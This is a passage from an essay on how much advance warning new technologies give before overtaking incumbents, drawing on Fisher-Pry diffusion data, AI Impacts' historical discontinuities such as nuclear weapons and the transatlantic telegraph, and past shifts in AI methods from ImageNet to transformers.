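A more basic problem is that lists of replacements consist mostly of replacements that happened. Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new technology has a few per cent of the market, it will go on to take the rest, but one of their own cases didn't follow this pattern. They predicted that plastic would replace half the metal in cars by 1981, about a decade after they published, and cars are still mostly metal. Their takeover times indicate how long a successful replacement takes, but not how often a challenger with 5 per cent of the market succeeds.

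### What lengthens the interval

Motor vehicles replaced horses twice in the United States, at very different speeds. On the roads, Grubler puts the takeover time at only 12 years. He suggests it was this short because horses and cars both had working lives of about 10 to 12 years, so owners could switch when they next needed a replacement. Catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, also took 12 years to spread through the American fleet.

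The change was much slower on farms. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, studied the spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960 and concluded that farmers had good economic reasons to wait. Tractors kept getting better, and horses, which needed a lot of labour, became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose.

A challenger can be held back even longer when the things it depends on are missing. Cars needed roads, filling stations, oil refineries and sheet steel. Grubler estimated in 1997 that the United States could in principle replace its whole car fleet with zero-emission vehicles in two to three decades, but that the energy supply and distribution they would need could not spread in that time. A challenger that fits into existing arrangements avoids much of this delay. Nakicenovic notes that electric-arc steelmaking was in use by about 1900, well before the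 basic-oxygen process, but spread more slowly. He suggests that the basic-oxygen process probably spread faster because it resembled the open-hearth and Bessemer processes that steelmakers already used.

Incumbents may also improve when a rival threatens them. Historians call this the sailing-ship effect, from the belief that sailing ships improved most after steamships appeared. CRT monitors may be an example, since Sony brought out a flat-screen version and CRTs retook the lead in resolution after 1996. But data from Sood and colleagues give little support for the effect as a general rule. Technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps, with longer gaps between them, possibly because more rivals had to share the same money and researchers. This is only a correlation across six markets, and it doesn't compare each incumbent before and after a threat appeared, so some incumbents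 may still have improved in response to a rival.

Niche markets lengthen the interval by giving a challenger buyers while it is still inferior. LCDs had lower resolution than CRTs but were compact, which mattered to people who wanted portable computers. The management scholar Clayton Christensen built a well-known theory on such cases. He argued that newcomers sell a simpler, cheaper product to customers whom the leading firms neglect, and then improve it until it satisfies the main market. The leading firms see the product early but dismiss it because their best customers don't want it.

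Sood and Tellis found less of this pattern than Christensen's theory implies. Of the 17 technologies that entered the market behind the leader, nine came from firms already in that market, and only two were cheaper than the leading technology. Christensen's defenders could reply that the test misses his main evidence, because his best-known cases are successive sizes of disk drive, which would all count as one magnetic technology in Sood and Tellis's data. The dispute is partly about where one paradigm ends and the next begins. On either view, outsiders can observe a technology before it overtakes the leader if it first sells as a niche product, but not if it is already ahead when it goes on sale.

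### Eight replacements and their dates

The table below gives the four dates for each of eight replacements, where the sources record them. For the last three, the "Serious rival" column gives the year when the challenger would have reached 5 per cent of the market on Fisher and Pry's curve.

| Challenger and incumbent | First version | Serious rival | Ahead in performance | Dominant in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
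| Jet and piston aircraft | 1939, first flight | Early 1940s | 1945, official speed record | After 1958, passenger travel |
| Arc-discharge and incandescent lamps | 1908, on sale | – | 1908, light per watt | Not for many decades |
| LCD and CRT monitors | 1967, on sale | – | 1996, then 2001 for good, resolution | – |
| Inkjet and dot-matrix printers | 1975, on sale | – | 1987, resolution per dollar | – |
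| Bessemer and crucible steel | 1857, patent | – | – | By 1880, almost 90 per cent |
| Electric-arc and open-hearth speciality steel | About 1900, in use | About 1915 | – | 1947, half the market |
| Basic-oxygen and open-hearth steel | – | About 1961 | – | 1968, half the market |
| Detergent and soap, United States | – | About 1945 | – | 1951, half the market |

The table has gaps because researchers seldom record both performance and market share, and almost nobody has recorded when informed people began to expect the challenger to win. The jet is the only case with all four dates.

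The intervals also depend heavily on the measure. Arc-discharge lamps gave more light per watt than incandescent bulbs from the day they went on sale, but incandescent bulbs kept most of the market for decades, so bulb makers had decades of warning and buyers who cared about efficiency had none. For monitors, counting the last crossing instead of the first changes the date by five years. The inkjet's 1987 crossover is based on a measure that includes price, and laser printers never led on that measure in Sood and Tellis's data, which run to 2002.

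For steel, the date when one process overtook another depends on which rivals and which market one counts. Basic-oxygen steelmaking reached half of the combined output of the basic-oxygen and open-hearth processes in 1968, but it didn't pass half of all American steel until the 1970s because electric furnaces were growing at the same time. Electric-arc furnaces reached half of the speciality market in 1947, but in the mid-1980s they still produced less of the country's steel than the basic-oxygen process did. Nakicenovic expected them to overtake it within two decades. Electric steelmaking therefore took 47 years to overtake its rivals in the speciality market and more than 80 in the market as a whole.

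### Why market share overstates the warning

A new technology's market share usually lags behind its performance because existing equipment lasts a long time, complementary products are missing, and high prices deter buyers. In Sood and Tellis's sample, 32 of the 36 technologies cost more than the leading one when they first went on sale. Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous ability, which matters as soon as one user has it.

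In Sood and Tellis's sample, leading firms lost their position about ten years after a new technology overtook the old one in performance, and the new technology's total market share usually passed the old one's around then too. In Fisher and Pry's cases, with the median takeover time of 26 years, a new technology takes 17 years to go from a 5 per cent share to half the market. If the same rough ten-year lag applied to those cases, the new technology would overtake the old one in performance ten years before reaching half the market, leaving seven years of warning instead of 17.

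The ten-year lag is only a rough guide because the two datasets cover different products, mostly electronics in one and mostly materials in the other. The lag matters most for the fastest replacements. If a takeover lasts less than about 15 years, the challenger would already perform better when it reached 5 per cent of the market, so anyone who waited for that share before paying attention would have no warning.

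## Sudden jumps in the historical record and whether they could be seen coming

The largest jumps in the history of technology are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a new paradigm gives warning, because they were far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded and revised until 2020) is a systematic attempt to collect them.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

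The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. To find them, they asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google's images for abrupt graphs, and offered a bounty ($50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). They then looked for measures of progress with usable data, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day. By 2020 they had finished 21 case studies covering 38 trends. (Grace's summary of the project gives both 37 and 38, but the full results use 38.) About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

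AI Impacts measured each jump as it had the Fairey Delta 2's. It calculated the earlier rate of progress as the average between the previous data point and an older one, chosen by eye. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a larger example. The longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which is over 130 years of progress at that rate.

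AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, since it is not very surprising for a point to miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. After a single jump, the researchers kept using the old rate. They recognised a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row, so one burst of progress could count as two jumps.

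### Ten jumps of more than a century

The researchers found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends, and traced them to 63 events. Ten of these events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and the other 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. These are the ten, with AI Impacts' estimates of their size:

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
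| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
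| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or 1 per cent in a decade. But because each jump was so big, such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the average trend. A jump next year is therefore unlikely, though there is about a one in seven chance that any given stretch of progress will come in a jump.

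The annual rate depends on how one counts. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02 per cent, because a few series cover thousands of years with poor data.

Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, while the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any. A regular trend is therefore some evidence that a jump is less likely, but explosives had improved only slowly for about a thousand years before they jumped in 1945. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960, so jumps don't seem to have become more common recently.

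### Why a jump often means faster progress afterwards

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) gives the most extreme example. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. Between 1945 and 1960, that is a doubling about every 18 months.

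The rate of progress can also change without a large jump. When jet-propelled cars began to set land speed records, the rate went from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the long-run average. Someone waiting for a jump would have missed the change in rate, which mattered more, as it did with jet aircraft.

Grace describes the link between jumps and changes of rate as a quick observation that needs checking. Some large jumps were followed by long periods without progress. Egyptian builders raised five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for four decades. These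 jumps came mainly from spending more money. A new method usually has many cheap improvements left to find, but a much larger version of an old one may have none.

### Aircraft, cables and missiles

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. In June of that year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record liner. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already reach about 30 mph, close to the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But the crossing was about 1,600 miles, and the earliest aircraft flew only a few hundred feet. By the time aircraft could fly that far, they had been getting faster for 16 years, so the record for the crossing rose by all of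 that progress at once.

Someone who followed aircraft could have seen speed and range rising and worked out that the first crossing would break the record by a wide margin. People did expect a crossing. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for one before the First World War and suspended it during the fighting. So there were at least five years of notice, although a prize shows only that people thought the flight worth attempting, and many prizes go unclaimed.

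The transatlantic telegraph was similar. Telegraphs already worked on land, and the obstacle was the length of the cable. The promoter Cyrus Field and his companies made five public attempts between 1857 and 1866. The first working cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. An observer could have predicted the size of the jump for short messages, but not its date. The 1858 cable failed within weeks, and replacing it took eight years, mostly because Field struggled to find backers.

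For the intercontinental missile, one can even calculate a minimum size for the jump in advance. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range determines its speed. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Its speed over the ground is *v* divided by the square root of two. A distance of 2,600 kilometres, about the shortest Atlantic crossing, needs a launch speed of 5 kilometres a second and a ground speed of about 7,000 knots. The aircraft that set the record in 1945 managed 288. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the jump would have been less than a century only if the missile had travelled below 2,314 knots,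 and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

Grace concludes that people could plausibly have predicted the jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the speed a rocket would need to cross an ocean could be calculated from simple physics. The argument is convincing about the size of the jump but less so about its date. Grace does not plot the range of rockets between Germany's V-2 of 1944 and the Soviet R-7 of August 1957, and both superpowers kept much of that work secret.

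But governments acted early. According to RussianSpaceWeb's chronology, an American company began work on a forerunner of the Atlas intercontinental missile in April 1946. The Soviet government started a large missile programme that May. Specialists therefore took the long-range rocket seriously 11 years before it worked.

In all three cases, the jump appeared in a record that covered every method, while progress within the new method was much smoother. The V-2 set an altitude record that AI Impacts counts as a jump of 120 years. Grace suggests that some later altitude records would not have surprised anyone who had extrapolated the trend for liquid-fuelled rockets alone.

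### Nuclear weapons and superconductors

No trend in explosives pointed to the atomic bomb. Physicists had known since 1903 that radium contained vast stores of energy, but not how to release it on demand. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a possible way in 1933. If one nuclear reaction released neutrons that set off more than one further reaction, the number of reactions would grow exponentially. Nobody knew of a reaction that would do this, but Szilard saw the military use and kept the idea secret. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 but attached little importance to it.

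The missing piece was fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calls it "totally unexpected", unlike particles such as the neutrino, which physicists predicted long before detecting them. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it.

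Physicists then recognized the implications very quickly. Szilard called the news "very sensational" in a letter of 25 January 1939, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*. The next day, Fermi and Niels Bohr discussed fission publicly at a conference in Washington. Only two people are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years, but Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week of the news. By the end of April, Joliot-Curie's group had published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and the *New York Times* had run an article on the possibility of huge explosions.

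Even so, most scientists doubted that summer that a highly explosive chain reaction was possible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology*. The strongest early case for a bomb came in the spring of 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in England, realised that one could be made with uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. They told the British government privately. Open publication on fission had almost stopped by then, so an ordinary reader of journals had about eight months of evidence in 1939, then almost none for nearly six years, until Hiroshima.

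*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) explains the size of the jump by two physical facts. Nuclear fuel stores roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy by weight as chemical fuel, with almost nothing in between. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers could not start with a weak version and improve it. A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the power of only 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that the relevant measure is power by weight, on which the Davy Crockett is much closer to other nuclear weapons. It is also unclear whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945.

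Superconductors are materials that carry current without resistance below a certain temperature. Researchers discovered the first in 1911, at 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the record then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. A successful 1957 theory led most physicists to believe that superconductivity was impossible above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found it at around that limit in a ceramic, a class of material few would have expected to work. The following year, a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. That gain of about 60 kelvin would have taken nearly 150 years at the old rate, close to AI Impacts' figure of 140. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

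The 1986 ceramic was not far enough above the trend to count as a robust jump. On a plot of temperatures, it would have looked like little more than a good year, but someone who knew the theory would have noticed that a new kind of material had reached the supposed limit and that related compounds were easy to try.

### How long the warning was

Here are the three dates for each of the main cases. The date of recognition is when people with relevant knowledge first acted as if the new method might succeed.

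| Case | First public sign | First expert recognition | Event | Recognition to event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic flight | 1903, first powered flight | By 1914, prize and would-be competitors | June 1919 | At least 5 years |
| Intercontinental missile | 1944, V-2 | 1946, American and Soviet projects | August 1957 | 11 years |
| Nuclear weapons | January 1939, news of fission | Early 1940, Frisch and Peierls | July 1945, first test | 5 years |
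| Warm superconductors | 1986, first ceramic | 1986–87, other researchers follow | 1987 | A year at most |

The jumps from transatlantic flight and the missile were visible beforehand in the new technology's own trend. Nuclear weapons and warm superconductors followed discoveries that hardly anyone expected. The bomb still gave about as much warning as the aeroplane, because after physicists discovered fission, the United States had to build a vast industry to obtain the material. Ord notes that it spent more than a hundred times as much on the project in the last three years as in the first three. A laboratory could mix and test a new superconducting ceramic without building an industry first. The warning after a discovery depended on how much work remained and whether money could speed it up.

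The bomb's five years of warning were also private. Counting from Szilard's insight would lengthen the interval to about 12 years, and MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces Grace's case study of Szilard, notes that people cite him as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years ahead. But he could not have shown anyone a working reaction before 1939, so other physicists had reason to treat his idea as one speculation among many.

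The pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun fit neither description well. Each happened mainly because someone decided to build on an unusual scale, although the bridge also relied on a new theory of how stiff a long deck needs to be. A single decision like this can produce a sudden jump when past achievements lag far behind what engineers could do. Ships and bridges of that size take years to build in public view, but the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, was a military secret. Its shells rose about 25 miles. The earlier record was around one mile, probably because nobody had previously wanted a gun that fired a tiny payload and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

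### What new methods look like when they arrive

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) describes four patterns he noticed while working on AI Impacts' cases. He did not test them statistically and thinks there is about an even chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

The first versions of new technologies are nearly always bad. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication, and Alcock and Brown crash-landed at the end of the first nonstop transatlantic flight. Inventors who want to show that a method works at all give up everything else, so even a method with a great future normally has a poor first demonstration. The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception. Uranium-235 and plutonium were so scarce, and the war so urgent, that the designers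 solved the practical problems before testing anything.

Progress speeds up after a sudden jump. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. Before 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the laser appeared in 1960, that intensity doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Computer hardware is an important exception because its long-run trend has been steady.

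The other two patterns are that smaller advances tend to precede the breakthrough and that these advances often follow a long stagnation. During the Second World War, for example, researchers on the atomic bomb project used explosives to make extremely bright flashes, which made the laser's later jump much smaller than it would have been. Korzekwa acknowledges that some of this may only reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 1950.

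Experts also disagree about what will work until someone shows that it does. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb thought it would fail entirely. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years. Korzekwa adds that these experts usually agreed on the outline of the problem and knew what they didn't know.

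An observer who waits for experts to agree may not recognise a challenger until the day of the jump. Korzekwa's examples all eventually succeeded, so they cannot show how often a lone believer turns out to be wrong.

### Objections to the base rates

AI Impacts chose trends that somebody thought might contain a jump, so the rates of jumps it found are too high for technology in general. It acknowledges this and calls the results a loose upper bound. Jumps it missed could partly offset the bias, since it examined some trends only over short periods.

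In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid choosing technologies because they had jumps. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably were not thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He classed 12 of the jumps as big, or 24 per cent of the sample. These are one person's judgements, and he suspected that his interest in jumps led him to see too many.

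He then guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10 per cent. To estimate how often big jumps occur, he left out printing and counted the years from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average wait was 88 years, or about 1 per cent a year, which is several times AI Impacts' 0.2 per cent for trends that had at least one large, robust jump. But the 1 per cent applies only to technologies that will have a big jump at some point, and nobody knows in advance which those are. Multiplying 10 per cent by 1 per cent gives 0.1 per cent a year for a technology picked at random, the same as AI Impacts' average.

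An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two projects had eight technologies in common and that AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of them, which fits the guess of a third. The researcher also pointed out that some headings on the list, such as robotics, cover many technologies. A jump under a broad heading is weaker evidence about any one of them. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump to 30 per cent. If there is one, he put its chance at perhaps 2 per cent a year, which gives 0.6 per cent a year overall. He based this on forecasting experience rather than a calculation.

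Another objection is that the size of a jump depends on what one measures. The atomic bomb was worth about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but it may have been no progress at all in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of making an early bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 prices, or $111,000 with development included, against about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that curve shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s jump from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

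One commenter on Sempere's essay went further, arguing that somebody with enough hindsight can make any development look smooth, and that it matters more whether the people affected had time to react. Sempere answered that he had not searched for smooth measures, and that if such smoothing had occurred, his count of big jumps would be too low.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that smooth measures could help people avoid surprises because they are easier to extrapolate. That works only if the measure tracks what people fear. A chart of cost per ton of explosive would not have helped anyone foresee that in 1945 one aircraft would become able to destroy a city with one bomb.

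Jumps may be rarer where people are spending heavily to improve the measure in question, because many teams looking for improvements should find the small ones as well as the large. The smooth trend in the cost of explosives fits that idea, as does the history of the Atlantic liners. Between 1841 and 1909, shipping companies competed hard for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest crossing, and AI Impacts finds only one jump in that period, equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. But Grace leaves the question open, and some of the best-funded projects of the twentieth century produced the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile. A commenter on Sempere's essay also recalled that several of AI Impacts' jumps came from sudden increases in spending. Even the liners are imperfect evidence, because although competition kept their own progress gradual, the first aircraft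 to fly the route non-stop was still four times as fast.

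## Past changes of method in AI and how long each was visible beforehand

AI researchers have changed their basic method six times since 2010. In most cases, a public contest recorded scores before and after the change, and early results from the new method were usually published too, so these changes are easier to date than those in steel or shipping. Five of them replaced an older method entirely or almost entirely. The sixth, training language models to reason at length, may add to the old method rather than replace it.

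### Image recognition

Until 2012, the best programs for labelling photographs relied on features that people had designed, such as statistics about the edges around each point in the image. A deep neural network learns its own features from the pixels. The main test was the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's first five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, gives the contest's error rates before 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives those from 2014 on.

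| Year | Best hand-designed features | Best deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | none entered |
| 2011 | 25.8% | none entered |
| 2012 | 26.2% | 16.4% |
| 2013 | – | 11.7% |
| 2014 | – | 6.7% |
| 2015 | – | 3.57% |
| 2017 | – | 2.25% |

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, came from three researchers at the University of Toronto and was the only deep network entered. The older methods had stopped improving, and the best of them did slightly worse in 2012 than in 2011. By 2013 the vast majority of entries were deep networks, and in 2015 one had a lower error rate than a trained person, who got about 5 per cent wrong.

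AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement equalled three years of progress at the earlier rate if one extrapolates the error rate itself, four if one uses its logarithm and six if one uses its reciprocal. None of these figures is reliable, because the earlier trend is based on only two contests. The later results suggest faster progress from then on as much as a one-off jump. The best error rate fell by 9 per cent between 2010 and 2011, by 36 per cent in 2012 with AlexNet, and by 29, 43 and 47 per cent in the next three years, so AlexNet's gain was about average for the period it began.

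Deep networks were already winning on easier tests. Convolutional networks, AlexNet's type, could read handwritten digits by 1989, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* cites a 1998 description of LeNet as the pioneering work in classifying images. Early in 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues) reported the best published results on three small benchmarks. Later that year, a network from the same laboratory won a contest in recognising traffic signs, making half as many errors as people and a sixth as many as the best non-neural method. That comparison comes from *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose team built the winner. In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan,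 Meier and Schmidhuber) reported cutting the error on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, from 18.5 per cent to 11.2.

A well-informed observer therefore had 8 to 20 months' warning of the ImageNet result of October 2012, depending on which of these papers should have been convincing. Few people in the field acted on it. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes three pioneers of deep learning, who recalled that convolutional networks had been "largely forsaken by the mainstream computer vision and machine-learning communities" until 2012. Doubters had some reason for caution, because a method that can sort tiny pictures into ten categories may fail to sort large ones into a thousand.

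The change came once computation became cheap enough to train large networks, and anyone could have tracked that cost. Large networks needed more calculation than ordinary processors could deliver, but graphics chips, built for video games, ran them up to a hundred times faster. Training on one set of Chinese characters took a few days with graphics chips, and Cireşan and colleagues estimated that it would have taken more than a year without them.

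### Machine translation

Phrase-based translation programs cut a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations for each in a huge table compiled from existing translations, and searched for the most fluent combination. Researchers used neural networks as parts of these programs long before neural networks replaced the programs. According to *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), researchers had used the networks widely since 2003, but mostly to supply one extra score or to re-rank the program's candidate translations.

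Fully neural translation became a serious rival in 2014. The usual measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches one by a person. These are the scores for English to French on the test from that year's WMT, the field's annual contest:

| Date | System | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Winner of the contest, phrase-based | 37.0 |
| September 2014 | One neural network | 28.5 |
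| September 2014 | Five neural networks combined | 34.8 |
| October 2014 | Eight neural networks combined, with a dictionary for rare words | 37.5 |
| September 2016 | One neural network, Google | 38.95 |

In September 2014, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported that a combination of five networks beat an ordinary phrase-based program, which scored 33.3. Seven weeks later, in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) became the first to pass the contest's best score, largely through engineering. Their single network scored 31.5. Its fixed vocabulary left it unable to handle unusual names, so they trained it to point to the source word it could not translate and looked that word up in a dictionary, which raised the score to 33.1. Combining eight such networks raised it to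 37.5. Two fairly simple repairs had closed a gap of more than five points to the contest's best score, which could have looked like a fundamental weakness.

The record curve rose by only half a point at the crossover, but users of Google's translator saw a larger improvement. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the neural system made 60 per cent fewer errors than the phrase-based one on several major language pairs. Users received two years of progress at once because the new method went into the product late. The paper adds that neural systems had previously been less accurate than phrase-based ones, especially with very large training sets. Speed was another obstacle to putting them into products. In October 2016, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang tested 30 translation directions, built faster software and concluded that neural systems could be used in production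 (*Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*).

Human judgements of translation quality put the crossover later than BLEU does. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that Edinburgh's neural systems came first or tied for first in seven of the eight translation directions they entered in the 2016 contest, among systems trained only on the supplied data. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports that Edinburgh's systems tied for first in 11 of 12 directions a year later. Measured from September 2014, the warning was under two months by BLEU and almost two years by human judgement across many languages. An observer who took the first neural translators seriously in 2013 would have had about a year's warning before the BLEU crossover.

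### From recurrent networks to transformers

The neural translators of 2014 were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary of the earlier words. The most successful type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), designed to retain information for longer. In June 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. It compares every word in a passage directly with the others, an operation called attention. During training it processes all the words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

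The transformer arrived in machine translation without public warning. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, already reported 28.4 BLEU from English to German, more than two points above the previous best. Neural translators had used its central component, attention, since September 2014 to help a recurrent network find the relevant part of the source sentence. But an observer who saw attention working in 2014 had little reason to think it could replace the recurrent network.

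Language modelling, the prediction of text, took longer to change. Researchers score it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On WikiText-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, the best published perplexity fell from 37.2 at the end of 2016 to 29.2 in March 2018, or about 18 per cent a year. In September 2018, a transformer built by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli reached 18.7. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken 2.3 years instead of half a year, so the result was just under two years ahead of the trend.

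In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They attribute about four-fifths of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and the Baevski and Auli transformer to a larger network, and the rest to better algorithms. Over the whole period, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress at that rate, though the plausible range is 3.3 to 46.

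It is harder to tell whether the transformer also changed the slope. Ho and colleagues compared the rate of algorithmic progress before and after several cut-off years. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but with other cut-offs the difference was usually marginal, and the data are too noisy to detect a modest change.

Experiments that train both designs side by side show a difference that grows with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers on the same kind of web text. For each design, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of compute, *C*:

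$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = b\,C^{-\beta}$$

The transformer's advantage, *f*, is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an LSTM trained with compute *C*. Setting the transformer's error at *C*/*f* equal to the LSTM's error at *C* gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The transformer's advantage is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, but it grows without limit as compute budgets rise if the transformer's exponent is larger. Gundlach and colleagues found that it is larger. The advantage was 7.9-fold at the higher of two error levels they compared and 29-fold at the lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extended to the compute budgets of 2017, their curves imply an advantage of about 77-fold.

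They are less certain about larger scales. Their biggest models had under 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while GPT-3 in 2020 had 175 billion, so a small error in either exponent would greatly change the extrapolated figures. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Ho and colleagues' estimate doesn't extrapolate from tiny models, but it assumes that the transformer's advantage is nearly the same at every scale.

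*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs with transformers of the same size on passages of about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This suggests that the transformers' advantage comes from making better use of distant context, which matters little in tests on short passages.

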